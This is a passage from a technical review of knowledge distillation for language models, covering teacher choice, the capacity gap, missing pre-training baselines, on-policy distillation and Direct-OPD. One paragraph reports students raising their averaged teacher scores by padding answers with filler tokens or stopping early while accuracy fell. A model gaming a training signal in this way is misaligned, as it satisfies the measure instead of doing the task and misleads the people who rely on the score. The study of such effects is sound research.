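Mix distillation, the proposed remedy, combines one part harder solutions (long ones, or those from a large teacher) with four parts easier solutions (short ones, or those from a small teacher). Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% when trained on a mixture of long and short solutions, compared with 43.4% for short solutions alone and 40.3% for long ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers gave 45.8%, about six points more than either teacher alone. With each mixture, Llama-3.2-3B scored about two points higher than with the better single source.

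### The missing comparison

These comparisons rank students after training but omit their scores before it. Suppose a student solves 50% of a set of problems, but only 45% after training on one teacher's solutions and 42% after training on another's. The first teacher is better than the second, but the developer should use neither. If the student had started at 30% and ended with the same scores, both teachers would have helped, and the choice between them would have mattered less than the decision to distil.

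Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original data and code and added the untrained students as a baseline. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The comparisons between teachers therefore largely showed which one harmed a small student less, rather than which one taught it more. A capacity gap could still explain the difference between two teachers, but a student's failure to learn from a strong teacher does not explain why the weaker teacher also made it worse.

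The amount of training probably contributed to the harm, since these students had already been through extensive instruction tuning and runs with fewer updates lost less accuracy on MATH-500. The number of updates may also explain the gains from mix distillation. Its code used ten times as many examples per update as the code for ordinary distillation, and so made a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave ordinary distillation the same batch size, training on the large teacher's solutions alone matched or beat the mixture. They tested only Qwen2.5-7B and the mixture of large and small teachers, so the gains for 3B students and for mixtures of long and short solutions still need the same check.

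The same problem can affect the filtered-output control. If an elaborate procedure beats plain SFT on the same teacher answers, it may have taught the student more, or it may have done less damage to the abilities the student already had. Distinguishing these explanations requires the student's score from before training.

### Tasks on which distillation helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which students had more to learn. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects, and chose the 15 tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher supplied all its correct solutions, up to about 150 per task. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 15 tasks. The two teachers in the last columns wrote the short and long solutions in the earlier experiment.

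| Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-solution teacher | Long-solution teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Every teacher helped every student on average, by 11 to 35 points, and the choice between two teachers never changed the result by more than 4.5 points. The 7B student, which started closest to its teachers, gained least and the 1.5B student gained most, so a wide gap between teacher and student mainly meant that the student had room to improve.

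There is still some sign of a capacity gap. The smallest student did better with the 14B teacher, while the other three did better with the 72B one. Kajitsuka and colleagues found this pattern in eight of the 11 tasks on which both teachers helped consistently, but in only two of ten when they compared short and long solutions. They conclude that the capacity gap does not consistently dominate, which is fair, although the pattern was common in the comparison of the 14B and 72B teachers. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. They repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable capacity gap, but none of those four had shown the pattern with the 14B and 72B teachers.

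The results for long solutions also contradict each other less than they seem to, because the students' answers differed greatly in length. On these tasks, students of the long-solution teacher wrote 339 to 449 tokens per answer on average. In the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-3B wrote about 3,400 after training on long solutions. A small student may be able to handle a few hundred tokens of reflection but not a few thousand.

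Much of the stronger teachers' advantage came from having more correct solutions. On a task about closing brackets, the 72B teacher solved 90 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When the researchers kept only the problems both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points. Across all 15 tasks, the 72B teacher led by 0.5 points without this filter and trailed by 1.4 with it. Li and colleagues had used the same filter throughout. The filter makes the comparison of solutions fairer, but it removes the harder problems that only a stronger teacher can solve.

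Distillation on the same examples can help one student but not another. The next table gives accuracy on two tasks where the gap between teachers and students averaged just under 30 points.

| Task | Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 | 58 | 89 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 73 | 88 |
| Counting objects | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 53 | 40 |
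| Counting objects | Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 55 | 56 |

In arithmetic, the smallest student learned far more from the larger teacher than from the smaller one, the opposite of what a capacity gap would predict. The 7B student could already do the arithmetic task, and training on either teacher's outputs made it worse. In counting, the 7B student's score fell by more than 25 points with either teacher, although both teachers were better at the task than the student.

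### The best teacher is not always the strongest model

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a public set of reasoning examples. In each one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT, normally on 31,600 examples, and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. In one set of experiments, they changed only the teacher.

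| Teacher | Coding questions, all benchmarks | Coding questions, programming | Mathematics questions, all benchmarks | Mathematics questions, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 0.5 | 30.6 | 49.0 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher overall, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher by 9% on one programming benchmark and by 8% and 23% on two science benchmarks. Choosing a teacher by these scores would therefore have led to the wrong choice. But weaker models are not always better teachers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, was a far worse teacher than QwQ-32B. Its student scored only 0.5% in programming, probably because it failed to produce usable programs at all.

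This result comes from only one student, though it is often cited alongside the capacity gap. If DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too hard for a 7B model, a larger student should do better when trained on them than on QwQ-32B's, but these experiments did not test a larger student. Another possible explanation is that QwQ-32B's solutions were more familiar to the student, since both models come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

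Guha and colleagues also tested whether filtering the teacher's answers helped. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 answers and tried several filters, each of which kept 31,600. Training on all the answers gave an average score of 41.9%, compared with 41.6% for a random half and 40.0% for answers that a GPT model had verified. No filter clearly beat using all the answers in programming or science either, so they left filtering out of their final recipe. A shortage of examples cannot explain why verification failed to help, because the random half was the same size. A filter based on known answers might have done better, since an answer key is more reliable than a model's judgement.

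### Three explanations for a strong teacher's failure

A strong teacher's solutions may require more capacity than the student has. They may also be unfamiliar in style or length, so the student needs more training to use them. Or the student may have learned something useful that the test doesn't measure, for example because its answers exceed the token limit.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, provide evidence on token limits. They blended the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answering model in different proportions to make teachers ranging from long-winded to brief. They did this with three pairs of models and used the teachers from each pair to train three students of up to about 1 billion parameters. All the teachers made from a given pair solved the same problems.

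Students trained on the longest solutions ran out of tokens in 51–87% of their answers, compared with 4–22% for students trained on the shortest. Training on short solutions gave higher overall accuracy in all nine combinations of student and teacher pair, by 1.7 to 19.2 points, but lower accuracy among finished answers in eight of the nine. Overall accuracy therefore depends on two abilities, solving a problem and reaching the end of an answer. The results do not prove that students learned to reason better from long solutions, because the students trained on them mostly finished the easier problems.

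A higher token limit would help a student that is still making progress, but not one that repeats itself. In these experiments, 14–80% of answers from students whose teachers wrote the longest solutions ended in a loop. When the researchers cut answers short and had the student give a final answer at that point, average accuracy rose only from 13.9% to 16.0%, still below the untrained students' 26.9%. This suggests that in most of the unfinished answers, the student had probably not found the solution before it stopped making progress. The training data may have caused this in some students. For example, OLMo-2-1B can process only 4,096 tokens, so 6–29% of its long training solutions were missing their endings.

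A study can separate measurement effects from a real failure to learn by testing the same student at several token limits and counting how many unfinished answers are loops. If the deficit disappears at a higher limit, the lower limit caused it. Kajitsuka and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on BIG-Bench Hard. With a limit of 512 tokens, the 3B student scored 75.7% after training on short solutions and 74.3% after training on long ones. With 1,024 tokens, it did slightly better after training on long ones.

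The effect of unfamiliar style is harder to isolate, because a reasoning model's long solutions differ from short ones in content as well as wording. Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions mostly changed how likely the student was to use words such as "wait" and "but". This shows that the student picked up the style, but it doesn't show that the style caused the lower scores. A more direct test would rewrite the strong teacher's solutions in the student's usual style while keeping every step. If the rewritten solutions worked well and the originals did not, the student was able to learn the reasoning. Shortening the solutions without changing their style would test the effect of length separately.

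A lack of capacity should persist after such rewriting and after much more training data, while unfamiliarity should fade with practice. Kim, Jung and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luo and others in which training on a small number of long solutions made small students much worse, and only the larger ones recovered fully with more data. This suggests that the students that recovered had been unfamiliar with such solutions and that the others perhaps lacked capacity, though still more data might have helped them too.

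Students of the same size can differ in how much they learn. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, lost much less from training on long solutions than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject. If so, teaching a small student more mathematics first might work better than looking for a weaker teacher.

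## Having the teacher score the student's own attempts

A small student can struggle to copy a strong teacher's long solutions. On-policy distillation avoids the need to copy them by having the student write every response itself and the teacher only score each token. This makes it harder to distinguish the teacher's data from the training procedure.

### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a simple version. Each training step has four parts:

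1. The student writes responses to a batch of problems.
2. The teacher processes each response once and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

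The updated student then writes new responses for the next step. The method doesn't use an answer checker. The teacher processes finished responses, which takes much less computing time than writing them.

Suppose the student has just written a doubtful step and only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.59 |
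| "Then" | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.11 |
| "Wait" | 0.01 | 0.40 | +3.69 |

If the student writes "So", the score is $\log(0.50/0.90) = -0.59$, and training makes "So" a little less likely here. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the score is −0.48. The same number with the sign reversed is the reverse KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} = 0.48,$$

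where the sum covers every possible next token $v$. Raising the average score therefore lowers the reverse KL.

"Wait" has the largest score in the table, but the student writes that token only once in 100 attempts, so it contributes little to the average. Forward KL weights the same comparison by the teacher's probabilities instead, and is 1.19 here, mostly because of "Wait". SFT on teacher-written text minimises forward KL on average, so it can teach tokens the student almost never uses. This is why Thinking Machines apply on-policy distillation to students that have already had SFT.

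Each score affects only its own token. An exact calculation would also count later tokens' scores toward an earlier token, but Thinking Machines found that including them didn't improve results. In their example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic, when the answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

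### Comparisons with SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teachers' responses and continued its training in two ways. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' responses only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
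| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results for a tenth of the computing time. The Qwen team also reports that distillation improved pass@64.

The two runs started from the same model but used different outside information. The distilled student learned from a much larger Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the 1,800 hours appear to cover only the student's training. A developer without such a teacher would have to add the teacher's training to that total. The comparison also has no run in which the student trained on more of the teachers' responses, so it doesn't show that scoring works better than demonstrations.

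Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on responses to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts. They estimate that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. By their count, distillation took about a ninth of the computation of the additional SFT if the teacher responses already existed, and a thirtieth if they still had to be generated.

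These ratios depend on an SFT run that Thinking Machines did not carry out. They extrapolated from smaller runs, and they note that the trend might have stalled. QwQ-32B wrote the demonstrations, but a different teacher, Qwen3-8B, scored the student's attempts because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model used in the compute calculation. Qwen3-8B is the student's own base model after further training by the Qwen team, so its guidance may have been unusually easy for the student to use. The experiment is good evidence that scoring can improve a student after SFT with little compute, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

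### Does the student have to write the text?

A cleaner test keeps the teacher and the loss the same and changes only the source of the training text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown. They independently varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL loss and the learning rate. In the main experiments, the teacher gave its full next-token probabilities at each position.

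The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered more than who wrote the text. Forward KL gave 71–73% with either text at every learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's text.

The three-token example suggests why. Forward KL pushes "Wait" up in proportion to the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for it, which is 0.39. With reverse KL the push is about 0.04, because the student's low probability scales it down. The teacher's text probably contains many positions like this one, where the student assigns very little probability to the useful token.

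The one advantage of the student's text was better results on harder versions of Countdown, under both losses. This fits the theory that students benefit from practice in situations they reach themselves, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later RLVR. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) is more favourable to the student's text, which worked better than the teacher's under both losses in its comparison. It also reports that on-policy distillation improved the result of later reinforcement learning even when its immediate benefit was small.

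Piskorz and colleagues also tested the claim that on-policy training protects a model's other abilities. They found that the learning rate mattered much more than who wrote the training text. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one.

A student trained on its own attempts may not need to keep generating new ones. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student answer every problem once before training. They stored those answers with the teacher's probabilities for each token and reused them throughout. The loss was the same as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and the student's own probabilities for those tokens still changed as it learned. Stored attempts gave better results than fresh ones for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs and cut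 training time by a factor of up to 11.4.

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions for three of the pairs. Overlap is the share of the student's 64 most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's 64.

| Student | Overlap with teacher | Untrained | Fresh attempts | Stored attempts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
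| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The 26.2% for fresh attempts comes from an earlier paper, so the first row is a looser comparison than the others. Across all 17 pairs, stored attempts helped most where overlap was low. Zhao and colleagues think that fresh attempts grow longer during training and become unlike anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful. The stored attempts come from the original student and are usually shorter.

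They also replaced the student's stored attempts with text written by the teacher, and accuracy fell for both pairs they tested. This agrees with Piskorz and colleagues' results, because the loss was a form of reverse KL. With forward KL, the teacher's text might have worked as well as the student's attempts.

### When a stronger teacher does not help

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The first is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers of similar accuracy. One was Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode turned off, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned teacher had more overlap with the student at first and produced the better student. The other teacher's overlap eventually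 caught up, but its student's accuracy did not.

These teachers differed in compatibility, but the second had also done its reinforcement learning on the same problems that the researchers used for distillation. In another of their experiments, using problems from the teacher's own training improved the results, so part of the second teacher's advantage may have come from having trained on these problems.

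The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student hasn't. A larger model trained in the same way as the student often doesn't meet this condition. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* reports the gains for several student-teacher pairs, averaged over six competitions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill-1.5B) gained 0.2 points from its 7-billion-parameter version and 3.5 from that larger model after additional reinforcement learning. It gained 8.1 points from JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.5 points from Qwen3-4B and 15.3 from a version of Qwen3-4B trained further on mathematics.

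*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* then reports the reverse experiment, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and R1-Distill-1.5B, its version before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning, as expected with a much weaker teacher. But it declined along nearly the same path to the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which was slightly better than the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 28.5% for R1-Distill-1.5B, 51.3% for JustRL-1.5B and 56.7% for R1-Distill-7B.

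The two teachers must have given very similar scores on the student's text. DeepSeek had trained both on the same kind of examples, and both apparently scored the habits that reinforcement learning had removed from JustRL-1.5B higher than the ones that replaced them. The larger model's extra ability helped it write its own solutions, but the student gained little of it through token scores. The experiment did not include SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, so it doesn't show whether that would have done the same damage.

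Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, offer a way to understand this. Let $J$ be a model's average reward on the task and $J^*$ that of an ideal model. The student's shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$J^* - J_{\text{student}} = (J^* - J_{\text{teacher}}) + (J_{\text{teacher}} - J_{\text{student}}).$$

A better teacher makes the first part smaller. Training affects only the second part, and does so indirectly, by reducing the KL between the two models. The teacher's reward does not appear explicitly in their analysis of the first update. The teacher's accuracy therefore limits how good a student can be if it matches the teacher completely, but is of little use for predicting how close the student will get or whether it will improve along the way. Agrawal and colleagues' example with three responses already showed that a step towards a better teacher can lower the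 student's reward.

Long responses create another problem because the teacher's advantage over the student can shrink as the student's attempt gets longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* measured this by cutting off long student attempts and having the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's own, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Limits of about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per response worked best, and runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens became unstable late in training.

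### SFT on the teacher's solutions first

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes training the student on ordinary demonstrations first when the teacher is incompatible. Qwen3-4B wrote 200,000 responses to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them with SFT. They then used on-policy distillation with the same teacher on about 30,000 other problems. This student overlapped more with the teacher from the start of on-policy distillation, and by the end it performed much better than a student trained with on-policy distillation alone.

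The first student had 200,000 more training examples than the second, which would probably have improved it even without any scoring afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT made the scoring more effective. Separating the two effects would require comparing how much each student gained during the on-policy stage, or giving the second student an equal amount of extra training.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with two students that were already instruction-tuned. One round of SFT on the teacher's text slightly increased overlap but lowered the final accuracy after training on stored attempts. The students' prior instruction tuning could explain the disagreement. A base model still has to learn how to lay out and finish a solution, while plain SFT often made instruction-tuned students worse in Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments.

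### What a further-trained teacher passes on

If a teacher needs new knowledge, the most obvious kind is the ability to solve the training problems. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* tests whether this ability matters by using two sets of 7,000 problems, one that both of a student's teachers got right and one that both got wrong. The table shows the change in the student's average accuracy on the six competitions, in percentage points.

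| Student | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B, further trained | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B, same recipe | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math, further trained | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B, same recipe | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The further-trained teachers helped by about the same amount whether or not they had solved the problems. The teachers had only one attempt at each problem, so the set they failed must include some they could solve on another try. Even so, the right answers to the training problems can't explain why one teacher helped and the other didn't, because both teachers had the same results on each set.

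The researchers suggest that part of what the student learns from the teacher is where to be uncertain. A model is nearly certain of the next token at some points in a solution and spreads its probability over several tokens at others. Reinforcement learning changes where these uncertain points fall. To test this, they built an artificial teacher from the student, R1-Distill-1.5B. At each position, they flattened or sharpened the student's probabilities to match JustRL-1.5B's uncertainty exactly, without changing the student's ranking of the tokens.

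An unmodified copy of the student would give every token a score of zero and teach nothing. The artificial teacher raised accuracy by 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 for JustRL-1.5B, so nearly half the benefit came without any change in which tokens the teacher preferred. Similarly, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on programming raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in mathematics competitions by 8.8 points. It probably passed on general habits of reasoning, since programming problems would have taught it little new mathematics.

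More training doesn't always make a model a better teacher. Light-R1-7B, another further-trained version of R1-Distill-7B, improved R1-Distill-1.5B's score by only 0.7 points. Across ten teacher-student pairs, students gained most from teachers whose pattern of certainty differed most from their own. This seems to conflict with the advice to choose a compatible teacher, but a student may need a teacher that is similar enough to follow and different enough to learn from. Ten pairs with only two students are too few to show how different the teacher should be.

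### Scores that point the wrong way

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured whether a teacher's scores favour correct responses. Their measure, informativeness, is

$$\mathcal{I} = \text{average score of correct responses} - \text{average score of incorrect responses},$$

where a response's score is the average over its tokens. If correct responses average −0.2 and incorrect ones −0.5, informativeness is +0.3. A negative value means that the teacher tends to prefer the student's wrong answers.

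Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers. The most accurate, a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, had negative informativeness throughout. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, also after reinforcement learning, whose informativeness started negative and became positive. They conclude that the strongest teacher was the worst, but their figures leave the size of the effect unclear. In the text, the strongest teacher's student scores around 2% on AIME 2025, but in the results table it scores 9.4% to 13.5%. The table's averages over seven benchmarks differ much less dramatically, at 26.7% for the 4-billion-parameter teacher's student and 28.1% for the smaller teacher's.

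A student that had already been through post-training averaged 34.4% on four competitions after distillation from the larger teacher and 33.4% after distillation from the smaller one. Wang and colleagues call this difference decisive, but it is only one point. The smaller teacher was this same student after reinforcement learning, and it also averaged 33.4%. Distillation had therefore given a fresh copy of the model the whole gain from reinforcement learning, raising its average from 8.7%. Kim and colleagues had got nearly the same result with plain SFT on an RLVR model's answers.

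A teacher can usually score correct responses above incorrect ones and still fail to improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, R1-Distill-7B failed to improve R1-Distill-1.5B, even though it gave a correct response a higher average score than an incorrect one about 75% of the time. The figure was 73% for JustRL-1.5B, a teacher that did improve the student. The researchers suspect that R1-Distill-7B's scores pushed the student's weights in directions that largely cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

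A student can also raise its average score without solving more problems. If a wrong solution has 100 tokens that average −0.5, adding 900 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.05. The student can also stop after a safe opening sentence, before the difficult steps where it would lose points. Wang and colleagues saw both happen, and accuracy fell as scores rose. Averaging the scores over a response makes this possible during training, although Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable" is reasonable for a student that matches its teacher completely.

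Limiting extreme scores helped. One method replaces each score $s$ with $\text{sign}(s)\log(1+|s|)$, so that −3.0 becomes −1.39 and small scores hardly change. With the smaller teacher, this raised the base student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%. With the larger teacher, it made almost no difference, and cutting scores off at a fixed limit worked better.

Like RLVR, on-policy distillation helped most when the student had few attempts. Wang and colleagues gave students up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and the untrained model gradually caught up. The Qwen team's improvement in pass@64 is consistent with this, since the distilled students still did better at 64 attempts.

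### Passing on a weaker teacher's improvement

If the useful part of a teacher is what further training changed in it, a developer could try to transfer only that change. Feng and colleagues do this in a method called Direct-OPD. It needs two versions of a small model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The student writes the responses, as usual, but the score for each token is now

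$$r(y_t) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a useful token from 0.05 to 0.20, and a stronger student already gives that token 0.40. Ordinary on-policy distillation would score the token at $\log(0.20/0.40) = -0.69$ and make the student more like the weaker model. Direct-OPD scores it at $\log(0.20/0.05) = +1.39$, which pushes the student to raise the token's probability.

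The method has a basis in theory. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best possible result then satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a problem. The two versions of the small model therefore contain a record of the reward that trained it. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and Direct-OPD also scores each token without regard to what follows, so in practice the record is approximate.

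Feng and colleagues used R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B as the two versions. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's score on AIME 2025 from 24.0% to 37.5%.

| Student | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

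R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B both improved, even though they were already better than JustRL-1.5B. R1-Distill-7B's AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50% when Feng and colleagues trained it to match JustRL-1.5B in the ordinary way.

Direct-OPD can also save computing time. In one comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the small model's improvement to the larger one took another four hours on eight GPUs. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate after the transfer than after its own reinforcement learning.

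The score can be misleading when both versions of the small model give a token a very low probability. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.00001 scores +2.3, the same as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Such tokens are more common late in long responses, where the student's text looks least like the small model's. After 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two competitions when trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 45.6% for responses of up to 6,000. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) keeps only the 10% of positions where the two versions differ most. This improved accuracy in seven of eight pairings of teacher and student and made no difference in the eighth.

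### Data, procedure and the teacher's scores

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain from on-policy distillation came from the student's own attempts and the teacher's token-by-token judgements of them. Generating new attempts during training was often unnecessary, and a fixed collection with the teacher's probabilities attached usually worked better. A developer can store and reuse that collection like any other dataset. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the data, even though it seems to come from the procedure because the teacher writes nothing for the student to copy.

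The filtered-output control replaces the student's text with the teacher's and reduces the teacher's judgement to a single chosen token at each position. If plain SFT does worse than on-policy distillation, that may be only because the student received less information. In the three-token example, a demonstration might show "So" or "Wait", while the teacher's full probabilities show that both are reasonable and that the student is far too sure of one.

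Direct-OPD also makes it harder to separate gains from the data and gains from the procedure. Its teacher is useful only because of an earlier training procedure, and the difference between two saved models is enough to transfer much of that procedure's benefit to a new student. Whether this benefit counts as data or procedure depends on whether the experiment includes the earlier training. The student receives it as outside information, but the developer first had to train the small model with reinforcement learning.

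None of these studies includes the full filtered-output control for on-policy distillation. Piskorz and colleagues come closest, but even their runs on the teacher's text used the teacher's full probabilities. A complete test would use the same problems and teacher to train copies of one student in four ways: plain SFT on the teacher's correct responses, the same responses with the teacher's full probabilities, stored attempts by the student with full probabilities, and fresh attempts with full probabilities. If every run used the same direction of KL, the differences between successive runs would measure the effects of using full probabilities, using the student's own text, and generating fresh attempts during training.

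## What large-scale model development shows

Commercial developers have tried distillation at a much larger scale than most of the experiments described so far. Their results are good evidence of what a combination of methods can achieve, but weak evidence of which part was responsible, because a developer preparing a release often changes the data, the base model and several training stages at once. The developer also has little reason to run a control experiment that will not improve the product, and it may not disclose its training data.

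### Early imitation of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly collected from public sources. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

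The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the student with the most training data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The students also became less toxic, like ChatGPT. But their accuracy on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving stayed the same or fell, and crowd workers often missed errors that the students stated confidently.

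A narrower dataset worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions about facts found in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of benchmark questions answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Student | Before training | Broad conversations | Narrow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
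| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The teacher and the training method were the same, so the difference came from the data. Format may explain part of it, because the benchmark accepts only exact answers. Answers in the narrow set were a few words long, while students trained on the conversations learned to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a better base model helps more than further imitation.

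Two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported much better results. Its smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As in 2023, the benefit depended on what the training examples covered. Almost half were mathematics problems, and the same student scored only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Claude.

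Several things had changed since 2023. DeepSeek's examples included long reasoning, while the ChatGPT conversations contained only finished answers. DeepSeek's dataset was also about 29 times the size of the largest imitation dataset, at about 4.3 billion tokens. The base models were stronger, and DeepSeek discarded wrong solutions to reasoning problems, although the experiments with incorrect solutions suggest that this mattered less. Lambert attributes the difference to the teacher, because he thinks models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to produce good training data. The teacher cannot be the whole explanation, because the narrow dataset in 2023 came from ChatGPT and still helped.

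### Reinforcement learning and distillation at 32 billion parameters

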